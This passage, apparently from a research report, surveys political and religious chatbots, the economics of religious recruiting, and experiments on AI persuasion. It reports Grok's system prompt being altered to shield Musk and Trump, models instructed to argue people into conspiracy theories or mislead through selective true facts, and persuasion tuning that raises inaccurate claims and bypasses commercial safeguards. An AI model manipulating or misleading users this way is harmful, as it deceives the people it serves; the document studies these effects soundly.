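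OpenAI cut off a Democratic chatbot too. In January 2024 the start-up Delphi built Dean.Bot, which imitated the congressman Dean Phillips, for a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise unlimited money) backing his run for president. The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action* explains that OpenAI's policy banned political campaigning with ChatGPT. Yen (2024), in *OpenAI Shuts Down ChatGPT Use in Bot Supporting Dean Phillips*, calls the shutdown the company's first move against the use of its technology in political campaigns. The super PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model. Sponsors can run such models on their own computers, where the maker cannot switch them off.

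Trump Media, which owns the social network Truth Social, launched Truth Search in August 2025 using technology from the AI search company Perplexity. Trump Media's chief executive, Devin Nunes, said it would make Truth Social "an even more vital element in the Patriot Economy", according to 404 Media's *Trump Is Launching an AI Search Engine Powered by Perplexity*. In Trump Media's press release (2025), a Perplexity executive promised "direct, reliable answers with transparent citations".

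Truth Social's AI search showed its sources, but their range was narrow. Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) reported that users might find their results limited to a small set of mostly pro-Trump outlets. A commentator in Genetic Literacy Project's *Truth Social rolled out an AI Chatbot* (2025) asked the chatbot how to deal with media bias. It recommended reading outlets across the political spectrum, but the sources it cited were four Fox News articles and a government report.

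In the Brookings test, Truth Search scored left of centre on both quizzes despite its conservative sources. Many of its citations had little to do with the question. When asked about funding public broadcasters, it cited one article on the subject and others on topics such as the Chinese Communist Party. The model was probably answering mostly from its training, with the citations adding little beyond a conservative appearance. Truth Search is therefore a borderline case of a belief-promoting chatbot, because the sources look like a deliberate choice but there is no evidence that Trump Media told the model what to argue. Condon (2026), in *'Hear it here first'*, reported for the Associated Press in August that the company was strengthening its commitment to Trump and Truth Social. It is unclear what this means for Truth Search.

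### Models that governments run

In May 2024 a research institute under China's internet regulator announced a language model based on Xi Jinping Thought, the president's political philosophy, which has been part of the constitution since 2018. Table.Media's *Dessert* (2024) clarified that the model was an aid to digital administration, for tasks such as navigating databases, and that Xi's philosophy played only a secondary role. Some people had jokingly called it "Chat Xi PT", and several Western outlets had mistakenly described it as a chatbot that would answer as Xi might.

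The regulator's own announcement gave the philosophy more prominence. According to Zhuang's *China rolls out large language model AI based on Xi Jinping Thought*, it described the core content as Xi's philosophy and selected cyberspace themes that fit the official narrative. But the listed functions were office tasks: answering questions, outlining reports, summarising and translating. The system was closed and still in internal testing. It might have kept officials' reports in line with approved wording, but it could not persuade the public, who had no access to it. It is unclear whether it ever left testing. Table.Media mentions other Chinese apps that let people study Xi's ideas in their free time, which come closer to promoting a belief.

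The US government launched its own chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. It is meant to answer practical questions, such as how to renew a passport, using official information from more than 29,000 government websites, according to Dellinger (2026), in *Trump Airbnb-ifies Government Services with AI-Powered America.gov*. It has no stated doctrine to promote, but it became politically contentious within days. IBTimes UK's *Trump 'Super Intelligent' AI Tool Stated Biden Won the 2020 Election* (2026) reports that it cited official records confirming Biden's victory, which Trump has long denied. The chatbot later became unavailable and reportedly stopped answering some political questions. A user who gets no reply can't tell whether the cause is a technical fault, a general rule against discussing politics or an attempt to avoid one embarrassing answer.

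### Slants that users are not told about

GIPPR's users knew its political leaning, but Elon Musk promotes Grok as "truth-seeking", a label that reveals much less about its politics. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt blocked it from naming Musk or Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Grok's developer blamed an employee and reversed the change, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

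That July, Grok received new instructions to assume that some media information is biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Fortune (2025) reports that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) links that behaviour to the update. In the same month, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk promised to "fix" the answer by morning, and the next day's version named low birth rates instead.

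Changing a model's whole political outlook is harder than changing one answer. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that it is "not actually easy" to make a model spread one person's ideology quickly. Grok shifted to the right on one of the two Brookings quizzes, but the other still classed it as an "establishment liberal". In the Post's test it mostly leaned left, but on trans rights it gave only the right-leaning position, which matches Musk's. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* takes the exception as a sign of deliberate intervention on particular topics. Users would have trouble spotting such a change because the chatbot's other answers would seem ordinary.

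A slant can also arise without anyone ordering it. These are the Post's results from June 2026:

| Model | Answers giving only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context, which is fair, since the Post limited answers to 30 words. But Gemini presented both sides 93 per cent of the time under the same limit. A second study, by Forum AI, also found that biased answers from ChatGPT and Claude leaned left. Gemini's did too, while Grok's mostly leaned right. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 per cent of the four chatbots' answers about elections contained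 a factual error.

These results give some support to the complaint behind GIPPR and Arya, and help explain why conservatives wanted their own chatbots. White (2024) and colleagues at the New York Times made both liberal and conservative chatbots by feeding models millions of posts from Reddit and Parler. A green party, an animal-rights charity or an atheist society could build one just as easily, and might well find ChatGPT too mild. But demand may be limited. When researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford showed AI answers to 10,000 Americans, people preferred neutral answers even to those that matched their own party.

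Users can allow for a chatbot's slant if it is declared, but a label like "conservative" doesn't tell them much about what the chatbot will say. Someone who chooses a conservative chatbot has not asked to be told that the Holocaust was exaggerated. Regulators have begun to take an interest in undeclared slants. A US proposal would treat hidden ideological aims as possible consumer fraud, and The New Republic asks who would decide what counts as "ideological".

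### How political chatbots compare with religious ones

Arya's instructions resemble the religious prompts that tell a model to assume a believer's views "without question". In both cases the sponsor sets the doctrine before the conversation starts. Religious and political sponsors also point to the bias of mainstream assistants, as the founders of the Catholic chatbot Acutis AI did. Torba treats the religious and political causes as one. The podcast summary of his *Shaping the AI Narrative* calls on Christians to shape AI around their faith, and he described Grok's antisemitic outburst as "a spiritual sign", according to the Combat Antisemitism Movement.

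Most political ideologies have no official authority that defines their doctrine. A Catholic who doubts an answer from Magisterium AI can check it against the Catechism, but no one can officially rule that GIPPR misstated conservatism. Xi Jinping Thought is an exception, because the Chinese Communist Party decides what it contains.

Political persuasion also differs from religious persuasion because a campaign needs one vote by a fixed date, while a church wants a convert to keep coming. Someone who regrets joining a church can usually leave, but a voter who later learns that a chatbot misled her cannot take back her vote. The winner then governs everyone, including people who never used a chatbot. Some voters already use AI to help them decide how to vote. The New Republic mentions a Baltimore man who once spent about 20 hours researching a ballot and needed only one hour with Claude's help.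 However, few Americans use AI directly to understand politics, according to a March 2026 survey that Schaul cites.

Unlike a political campaign, China's internet regulator can restrict rival chatbots as well as build its own, so its chatbot does not have to be more persuasive than the others. A government that enforces a religion can do the same.

Political chatbots also tend to make more claims that evidence can settle, such as who won the 2020 election, although evidence alone can't settle how heavily a country should tax the rich. Religious chatbots make checkable claims too, and can get a Bible verse or a church document wrong, but fact-checkers can't establish whether faith in Jesus brings eternal life. Researchers can therefore more easily find out whether a political chatbot has misinformed people as well as persuaded them.

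## What does the economics of religion predict when recruiting becomes cheap?

The economics of religion applies ideas about firms, customers and competition to churches, mosques and sects. A religious market is the set of groups competing for adherents in a society. The theory assumes that these groups respond to costs and rivals, and that people weigh what a faith gives them against what it asks. It can therefore be applied to a chatbot that lets a church hold a thousand conversations for what ten used to cost. But parts of the theory have fit the data poorly, so it matters which parts are used.

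### Paid clergy and hungry preachers

In *On the Revenue of the Sovereign or Commonwealth*, part of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that new sects kept winning people from established churches because of how their clergy were paid. A preacher who lives on his listeners' gifts has to keep them coming, while a priest with a salary or an endowment is paid whether they come or not. Smith compared begging friars to light infantry: "no plunder, no pay". He thought the Methodists of his day were much more popular than the older dissenting ministers, many of whom had by then acquired secure incomes, even though the Methodists had less than half their learning.

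The philosopher David Hume saw the same zeal but wanted to reduce it. In a passage that Smith quotes at length, Hume argues that preachers who compete for an audience will teach it to abhor all other sects and will exploit its credulity. He concludes that a wise government should "bribe their indolence" by paying them salaries. Szymkowiak (2017), in *Hume on Church Establishments, Secular Politics and History*, explains that Hume thought religion was rooted in the human passions and would not go away, so he hoped that a state church would at least calm it.

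Smith replied that zeal is dangerous only where a society has one sect, or two or three large ones. If it had hundreds or thousands, every teacher would try as hard as he could to win disciples, but with so many rivals none would attract very many, and they would have to learn some moderation. His example was Pennsylvania, where the law favoured no sect and, he had heard, people were good-tempered about religion.

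Both arguments can be extended to chatbots, though only by inference. Hume worried about what recruiters will say when their living depends on it, and that concern reasonably applies to an AI Jesus that charges by the minute. Smith's remedy seems less likely to work for chatbots, because his preachers had to live among their rivals. A chatbot talks to one person in private, so it can disparage another faith without anyone from that faith hearing it.

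### Does competition fill the pews?

For much of the twentieth century, sociologists assumed that religious variety weakens religion. In the best-known version, Peter Berger argued that the more worldviews people meet, the less plausible each one seems. From the late 1980s, Roger Finke, Rodney Stark and Laurence Iannaccone argued that variety strengthens religion. In *A Supply-Side Reinterpretation of the "Secularization" of Europe*, Stark and Iannaccone (1994) argue that empty churches reflect lazy suppliers more than a lack of demand. No single church can be both strict and permissive, or both worldly and otherworldly, so a free market fills with specialised groups that together reach more people than a monopoly could.

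Sweden was their main example. Taxes paid for the Lutheran state church, and about 2 per cent of Swedes attended its Sunday services in a given week. Another 4 per cent attended other churches, although those enrolled only a tenth of the population. A priest at Stockholm's cathedral told an American Lutheran minister, a friend of the two scholars, that the cathedral's large staff and their families didn't come to services on Sundays because they worked hard all week and liked to take the day off.

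To test the theory on more than anecdotes, researchers needed a number for religious variety. The usual choice was the pluralism index:

pluralism index = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one group's share of all religious adherents in a place. If everyone belongs to one church, the index is 0, and ten equal churches give 0.9. Stark and Iannaccone cite figures that give an index of about 0.06 for Denmark and 0.88 for the United States. In that comparison of Western countries, pluralism accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in weekly churchgoing, but the analysis left out six European countries where over 80 per cent of people were nominally Catholic. Chaves and Gorski (2001) point out in *Religious Pluralism and Religious Participation* that Europe's Catholic countries had little religious choice but higher attendance than the Protestant ones, which is the opposite of what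 the theory predicts.

Chaves and Gorski collected all the published tests they could find, 193 analyses in 26 articles and chapters. Participation rose with pluralism in 60 analyses and fell in 86, while 47 showed no significant relationship. Many of the 60 positive results were also suspect. In Finke and Stark's original study, of American cities in 1906, the correlation was −0.40 and became positive only when they adjusted for the share of Catholics in each city. But that share is part of both the pluralism index and the participation rate. The sociologist Daniel Olson showed that, in data like these, adjusting for any large group forces a positive result. He got the same reversal when he adjusted for an invented denomination made up of moderate Protestants, Jews and Mormons. After Chaves and Gorski excluded such cases and analyses that did not measure overall participation, 11 of the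 remaining 93 results were positive.

Voas, Olson and Crockett (2002) later raised a deeper objection in *Religious pluralism and participation*. They showed that the index and the participation rate can be correlated even when neither affects the other, because both are calculated from the sizes of the same groups. Two imaginary towns with two churches each, A and B, illustrate this. The percentages are shares of the whole population, and the remaining residents belong to no church.

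| Town | Church A | Church B | Participation | Pluralism index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town, before | 20% | 5% | 25% | 0.32 |
| First town, after | 20% | 15% | 35% | 0.49 |
| Second town, before | 20% | 10% | 30% | 0.44 |
| Second town, after | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.32 |

In the first town, A starts with 20 of every 25 churchgoers and B with 5, so their shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the index is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32. The index rises when the small church grows. In the second town, the large church grows and the index falls. Participation rises in both towns, but the figures don't show whether competition contributed. A researcher would conclude that pluralism raises participation if most towns in the data were like the first, and that it lowers participation if most were like the second.

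This objection also discredits most of the negative findings, so the majority in Chaves and Gorski's count cannot be used to support Berger's argument. Voas and his colleagues concluded that there was no compelling evidence of an effect in either direction. The economist Michael McBride (2004) wrote that their result undermined the entire debate.

Stark and Iannaccone defended the theory by arguing that pluralism mattered only so far as it increased competition. They also argued that conflict between religious groups could have the same effect as competition, which would explain why some places with little religious choice are devout. Chaves and Gorski reply that adding conflict makes the theory hard to tell apart from older explanations based on politics. Finke and Stark later narrowed the claim to the difference between having no choice of religion and having some. That is plausible, but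 it can't explain much about a country like the United States, where nearly every place has some choice.

Other researchers tried better methods. *Religious Pluralism and Religious Adherence in U.S. Counties* compared the same counties in 1980 and 1990, which removes the effect of lasting differences between them, and found that participation rose with pluralism. The study also warns about changes in the denominations between the two years. In *A Formalization and Test of the Religious Economies Model*, the sociologist James Montgomery proposed counting one market as more competitive than another if it contains all the same denominations and at least one more. His definition doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups, so it avoids the problem with the index. By this definition, a town with five churches would become more competitive if a chatbot helped a sixth get started, but not if each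 of the five bought a chatbot.

A claim that cheap recruiting will make whole societies more religious would therefore depend on the weakest part of the theory. Smith's simpler point, that groups try harder when their survival is at stake, does not rely on the pluralism index.

### What joining costs the convert

A chatbot makes recruiting cheaper for the church, but converts still have to make most of the same sacrifices. Iannaccone's best-known idea is that requiring sacrifices can help a church. Much of what a congregation offers, such as heartfelt singing or help in a crisis, comes from the other members, so people who take the benefits and contribute little make it worse for everyone. A church can't easily measure commitment, but it can demand things that the half-hearted won't do, such as wearing unusual clothes or giving up alcohol. Those demands keep out free riders, so the members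 who remain get more from one another. This helps explain why strict churches can keep their members while asking so much of them.

If Iannaccone is right, a strict church has reason to be wary of easy recruits. If a chatbot brings in 500 people who like the conversation but not the rules, the church must either relax the rules or lose most of those people. To screen recruits, the church could have the chatbot explain its demands early and plainly. This would probably bring in more committed members but fewer sign-ups, so a sponsor that measures success by the number of salvation prayers has little reason to do it.

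Religious capital explains why even a persuaded person may stay put. It is the knowledge, habits and attachments that someone has built up in one religion and would partly lose by leaving. Carvalho and McBride (2021), in *The Formation of Religious Beliefs and Preferences*, include familiarity with the teachings, belief that the rites work, and friendships with other members. In their simplest model, capital wears away at some rate d and grows with use:

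next period's capital = (1 − d) × this period's capital + this period's participation

The more religious capital someone has, the more she gets out of taking part, so she takes part more and builds up more capital. This predicts that most children will keep their parents' religion. Those who switch should tend to choose a similar faith, where more of what they know still applies, and should mostly switch as young adults, when other changes in their lives have already disrupted their habits. Couples who share a faith should be more observant than couples who don't.

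These patterns appear in surveys, but researchers knew most of them before they had the theory. Carvalho and McBride concede this and, following Iannaccone, say the theory's merit is that it derives so many findings from a single model. Some of the patterns also have rival explanations. For example, a Methodist may become a Presbyterian rather than a Buddhist because the doctrines are closer, or because she has more Presbyterian friends.

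The theory suggests that chatbots will draw most of their converts from neighbouring faiths or from people with no religion. A chatbot that argues well for Pentecostalism should convert Baptists more easily than Muslims. It could improve its chances with a Muslim by showing him how much of what he already believes about Abraham, Mary and Jesus he could keep, and a version built for Muslims can explain this more fully than a leaflet. But it can do very little about the harm that converting might do to his marriage or his standing with his parents.

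In the simplest version of the model, someone with no capital in a religion never begins to take part, because the later rewards are too small to justify the first dull visits. Someone else has to supply the first capital, which Carvalho and McBride allow for. A chatbot might do this quite well for people too embarrassed to ask, by explaining the stories, the vocabulary, and when to stand or sit. But it also builds capital in existing members, which makes them harder for other groups to recruit. If most chatbots serve people who already believe, as many reference tools seem to, cheap AI could reduce switching between religions.

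### A contest among recruiters

Smith described many preachers competing for the same disciples, which resembles what economists call a contest. Applying this model to religious chatbots is again inference, since no published study has fitted it to them. In a simple version, n equal groups compete for a fixed pool of people. Each group values winning the whole pool at V, and each conversation costs c. A group's share of the pool equals its share of all conversations.

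A group will keep adding conversations until one more brings in only what it costs. The gain from one more is V × (rivals' conversations) ÷ (all conversations)². If every group holds e conversations, the rivals hold (n − 1)e between them and the total is ne, so each group stops where

V(n − 1) / (n²e) = c, which gives e = (n − 1)V / (n²c)

The number of conversations each group holds, e, is inversely proportional to the cost of each conversation, c, so if c falls to a hundredth of its former level, each group holds a hundred times as many. Each group's total spending is c × e = (n − 1)V/n², which does not depend on c.

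In a hypothetical example, four churches compete for 10,000 seekers. Each church values each seeker at $100, so V is $1 million. At first a conversation costs $20 in a worker's time, and then a chatbot cuts that to 20 cents.

| | $20 per conversation | 20 cents per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations held by each church | 9,375 | 937,500 |
| Each church's spending | $187,500 | $187,500 |
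| Total spending | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| Seekers won by each church | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Conversations per seeker | 3.75 | 375 |

The four churches gain nothing from the chatbot, but none can safely do without it, because a church that still paid $20 while the others paid 20 cents would win almost nobody. All four might prefer that chatbots had never been invented. Seekers get a hundred times as much attention from churches, which some might enjoy and others would find unbearable.

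### What would change the result

The last row of the table is unrealistic, because nobody will have 375 conversations about salvation with four churches, which is more than one a day for a year. People would run out of attention long before the churches ran out of money, and the main expense of recruiting would then be getting someone to start talking. If $15 of the original $20 went on advertising and $5 on the conversation, making the conversation free would cut the cost by a quarter, and rival churches would soon bid up the price of advertisements. Much of the benefit would then go to whoever sells access to people, such as a social network, a search engine or an app store.

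Groups also have unequal costs. In a contest between two groups, each one's share of the pool is its rival's cost divided by the sum of both costs. With equal costs, they split the pool evenly. If one group's cost falls to a quarter of the other's, it gets 80 per cent. Better technology or government funding could give a group such an advantage. Religion Watch's *Is AI learning how to transform religion?* (2025) describes an AI from Turkey's state religious authority, the Diyanet, that reproduces the official version of Sunni Islam. A small independent mosque would struggle to match it. A ministry that refuses on principle to automate its conversations is also at a disadvantage, because its costs stay the same while its rivals' costs fall.

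On the other hand, cheap chatbots may help small groups most, because new sects, unlike large churches, lack staff to answer questions at midnight. Stark and Iannaccone argue that new groups keep entering a free religious market until it lacks the followers and resources to sustain another. Lower start-up costs should therefore mean more groups. If the four churches in the example became ten equal ones, total spending would rise from $750,000 to $900,000 and each would win only 1,000 people. That would be closer to Smith's Pennsylvania, provided the new groups are real congregations and not just websites.

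Chatbots could also change the total number of people who join any group. If they interest people who would otherwise have joined nothing, all the groups can grow at once, as Stark and Iannaccone would expect. Berger's argument suggests the opposite, since someone who hears ten chatbots defend ten faiths with equal fluency may decide that fluency proves nothing and trust none of them. Chaves and Gorski add that churches also compete with sports teams and mass entertainment for people's time, which chatbots would not increase.

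### Friends before doctrine

There is a good deal of evidence that friendships matter more than conversations in winning converts, though the contest model assumes that conversations win them. *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) bases a theory of conversion on observations of a small apocalyptic group on the American West Coast, which the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society identifies as the early Unification Church. Converts had felt some lasting strain in their lives, tended to look for religious solutions, thought of themselves as seekers, and met the group at a turning point. They also had to form a close bond with a member, have few or weak ties outside the group, and spend a lot of time with members.

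Doctrine mattered surprisingly little at first. In *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History*, Stark recalls that converts later said the beliefs had drawn them in, but he and Lofland had known them before they joined and had seen that this was not what happened. They described conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". McKinnon, a sociologist who has revisited the theory, treats converts' accounts as stories in which people reconstruct their own past. So a new Christian who credits a chatbot, as the young woman who asked ChatGPT about assurance did, may be sincere and still leave out the friend who suggested church.

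Later studies supported only part of the theory. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, found little support for the full list of conditions among American recruits to Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement, but their analysis suggested that close bonds and intensive contact were important. Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned from Process Models of Conversion?*, reviewed ten case studies of different groups and identified the same two conditions. Edward Breschel writes in the same encyclopedia that Lofland himself said the model was never meant for wider application. Studies like these are also unlikely to include people who changed their minds alone at home, because researchers who observe a close-knit movement meet people who joined through its members.

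Stark and Iannaccone include social ties in their theory, and their example from Latin America gives reason to doubt that a chatbot could convert a country. American evangelical missionaries worked there for decades with very little growth. The number of converts rose rapidly after the Second World War, when local converts took over most of the work. A chatbot resembles the foreign missionaries in that it can explain doctrine endlessly but has no family ties in the community.

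If friendship limits how many people a religion can recruit, automating conversation doesn't by itself raise that limit. Suppose a church has 20 volunteers who can each befriend ten newcomers a year. Together they can befriend 200 people a year, whether the church's chatbot talks to 1,000 or 100,000. The chatbot would help if it answered routine questions and left the volunteers more time for lunch with newcomers. This may be the most realistic way for it to increase the number of converts, even though it wouldn't persuade anyone itself.

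A chatbot might also imitate a friend. It can remember that a user's mother is ill and ask about her the next day, and users of at least one AI Jesus have reportedly grown attached to it. It is unclear whether such attachments help convert people as personal bonds did in Lofland and Stark's study. The converts in that study grew close to members of the group, so joining meant spending more time with them. Someone attached to a chatbot already has it on her phone and doesn't get more time with it by going to church. She may even feel less need to go. A user with few other ties is at greater risk, since Lofland and Stark argue that weak attachments outside the group help make a person open to conversion, and a companion that is always available could weaken them further.

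## How far can a conversation with an AI change factual and political beliefs?

In most of the large experiments, one conversation with an AI moves people's views by about 7 to 15 points on a 100-point scale, and much of the change fades within months. Participants rate how strongly they believe or support something, talk with a chatbot that takes a side, and then rate it again. This measures a much smaller change than conversion, which can involve joining a group, changing habits or risking the loss of friends.

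### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether an AI could talk people out of conspiracy theories. Believers described a theory in their own words and gave their reasons. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to change their minds, while a comparison group discussed an unrelated topic with the AI. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) puts the effect sizes in the two original experiments at 0.79 and 1.15, which are large by convention. Many researchers had assumed that a few facts would do little to weaken belief in a conspiracy theory, because believers distrust official sources and may hold the belief partly to fit in with a group.

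The approach also worked on beliefs with much deeper roots. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans in January 2025 who endorsed at least one such theory. Some discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to debunk it. Others talked to the same model about working from home, and a third group only read a warning that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the chat about working from home, and by 9.3 points more than the warning. Since the warning made the answer the researchers wanted equally obvious, participants were probably not just giving that answer to please them.

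The 13.1-point fall is close to the falls of 16.8 and 12.3 points in the 2024 experiments. Its Cohen's d is 0.64, compared with 0.88 for a fall of the same size in *Just the Facts*, where the starting ratings varied less.

About five weeks later, 896 of the participants came back, and Rabb and colleagues estimated that 49 per cent of the initial change in belief remained. Feelings changed less than beliefs did. The conversation did not change how favourably participants saw Jews overall, though it raised ratings by 7.3 points among the 266 who had started out unfavourable.

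A model debunking an old conspiracy theory can draw on decades of published rebuttals. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested AI debunking of new theories within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In these studies, with 472 and 1,042 participants, the AI lowered belief by about 7 points more than an irrelevant chat did, and by about 6 points more than a plain list of the known facts. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence and more on urging caution and asking questions.

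It is less clear whether such a conversation protects people against the next conspiracy theory. Two months after the conversations, a gunman was found hiding on Trump's property, and people who had talked with the debunking AI were less likely than other participants to think the truth about the incident would stay hidden. But in a similar follow-up planned in advance, the researchers found no effect on beliefs about a shooting at a Mormon church in Michigan. The planned test deserves more weight because the researchers had not registered the Trump study beforehand.

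### What makes a political chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran by far the largest experiments, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. In these, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The average effect was 9.4 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to see what made the models more persuasive.

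| What changed | Points added to the effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 draft replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same technique, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Further training on successful persuasive conversations | 0.3 (may be chance) |
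| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the user's mind, and used it to pick the best draft. With its help, Llama 3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this could help people who want to promote radical political or religious ideologies, because they could avoid the safeguards on commercial models. A sponsor would still need conversations with ratings of what users believed before and after. A church with a busy chatbot would have plenty of conversations, but probably not the ratings.

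The small gain from personal data is surprising, given how much people worry about political messages that target individuals. The models received participants' views and the reasons for them, and in some conditions also their age, gender and party. No method of using this information added more than a point.

Facts and evidence helped much more. The model was most persuasive when told to provide them. It did worse than average when told to use some techniques that psychologists favour, such as moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing experiences. Both worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible, though they might work better when a human uses them.

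### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and his colleagues counted 466,769 factual claims in the conversations and rated their accuracy with an AI fact-checker, which they had tested against professionals. The strategies that produced more claims also tended to persuade more, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points. Of all the claims, 81 per cent were accurate. But the accuracy of the newer GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it was told to concentrate on facts and evidence.

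The researchers also estimated what would happen if a sponsor combined the most persuasive model, instructions and techniques. The average effect would rise to 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start. The AI would make 22.5 factual claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate, in the average condition.

When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The falsehoods look more like a by-product of producing so many claims than the reason people were persuaded. Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

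An election is a harder test than most policy questions, since many voters already have a firm preference. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements usually do. Science News reports that chatbots supporting Trump moved Kamala Harris's voters toward him, and vice versa. According to a summary on Fabio Giglietto's website, roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

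Accuracy was a problem here too. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that the models can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when told to be truthful. If a model makes more errors when arguing for one party than for another, giving both parties the same chatbot does not make the contest fair.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories

A chatbot can argue people both into and out of false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o then argued for or against it. A version without the usual safeguards raised belief by 13.7 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by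 12.9, so its safeguards made little difference.

The study had no neutral conversation for comparison, but ordinary drift is unlikely to explain large shifts in opposite directions. The averages also don't show that shifts of 40 points or more were twice as common when the AI without safeguards argued against a theory (16 per cent of people) as when it argued in favour (8 per cent). Participants nevertheless thought the AI that promoted conspiracy theories had better arguments, and they came away with more trust in AI.

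The researchers found that a second conversation correcting the false claims lowered belief below its starting level, although the correction came immediately, before anyone had lived with the new belief or discussed it with friends. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.8 points, while arguing against a theory still lowered belief by 11.2 points. With that instruction, the model also failed to argue for the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to.

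Even so, accurate statements could mislead. The AI could mention suspicious details and leave out the context that explained them, a tactic researchers call paltering. A fact-checker who examines each sentence separately will miss this. A chatbot that answers from a one-sided library can mislead in the same way.

### Why these conversations work

The leading explanation is that an AI can quickly find many facts that bear on a person's own reasons, which vary widely from person to person. Rabb and colleagues found that 60 per cent of the claims participants made in support of the "great replacement" theory were each made by only one person. A leaflet could not answer all of these claims, and few human debunkers would know enough to do so.

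In *Just the Facts*, Costello and his colleagues tested this explanation on 2,193 people by changing one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| **First experiment, GPT-4** | |
| Ordinary debunking | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
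| Participants told that this was a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment, GPT-5.2** | |
| Ordinary debunking | 14.6 |
| A single message answering the person's reasons | 11.8 |
| Chat about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Only removing the facts and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. The AI did not need to appear neutral, avoid confrontation or wear people down with long replies. But the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the full effect, so some of these other features may matter a little. People who distrusted AI also changed their minds, though somewhat less than those who trusted it.

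The conversations with short replies contained about 18 claims instead of 26. If each claim added 0.3 points, as in the political experiments, the effect should have been about 2.5 points weaker. Instead it was slightly stronger, though that could be chance. For conspiracy theories at least, a few facts that address someone's actual reasons may change beliefs as much as a long list.

Personal data may add so little because people tell the AI what they think during a conversation, and it can respond to that without knowing their age or party. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, a single message that addressed the reasons people had given kept about 79 per cent of the effect of a full conversation.

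An AI can persuade people without planning how to find out what they know and want. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3 in a game where it had to persuade a strictly rational program to choose a particular policy. When o3 had to find out for itself what the program knew and wanted, it did no better than chance. When the targets were human, o3 did better than human persuaders, most clearly when it could see information about the targets' views.

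*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied 616 people in Britain, most of whom had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o about feminism. On an 11-point scale, a version assigned the view that feminism had not gone far enough moved people 0.96 points towards that view, and one assigned the view that it had gone too far moved them 0.38 points the other way. A version with no assigned view still moved people 0.37 points in the feminist direction, so an assistant can shift opinion without a sponsor instructing it to.

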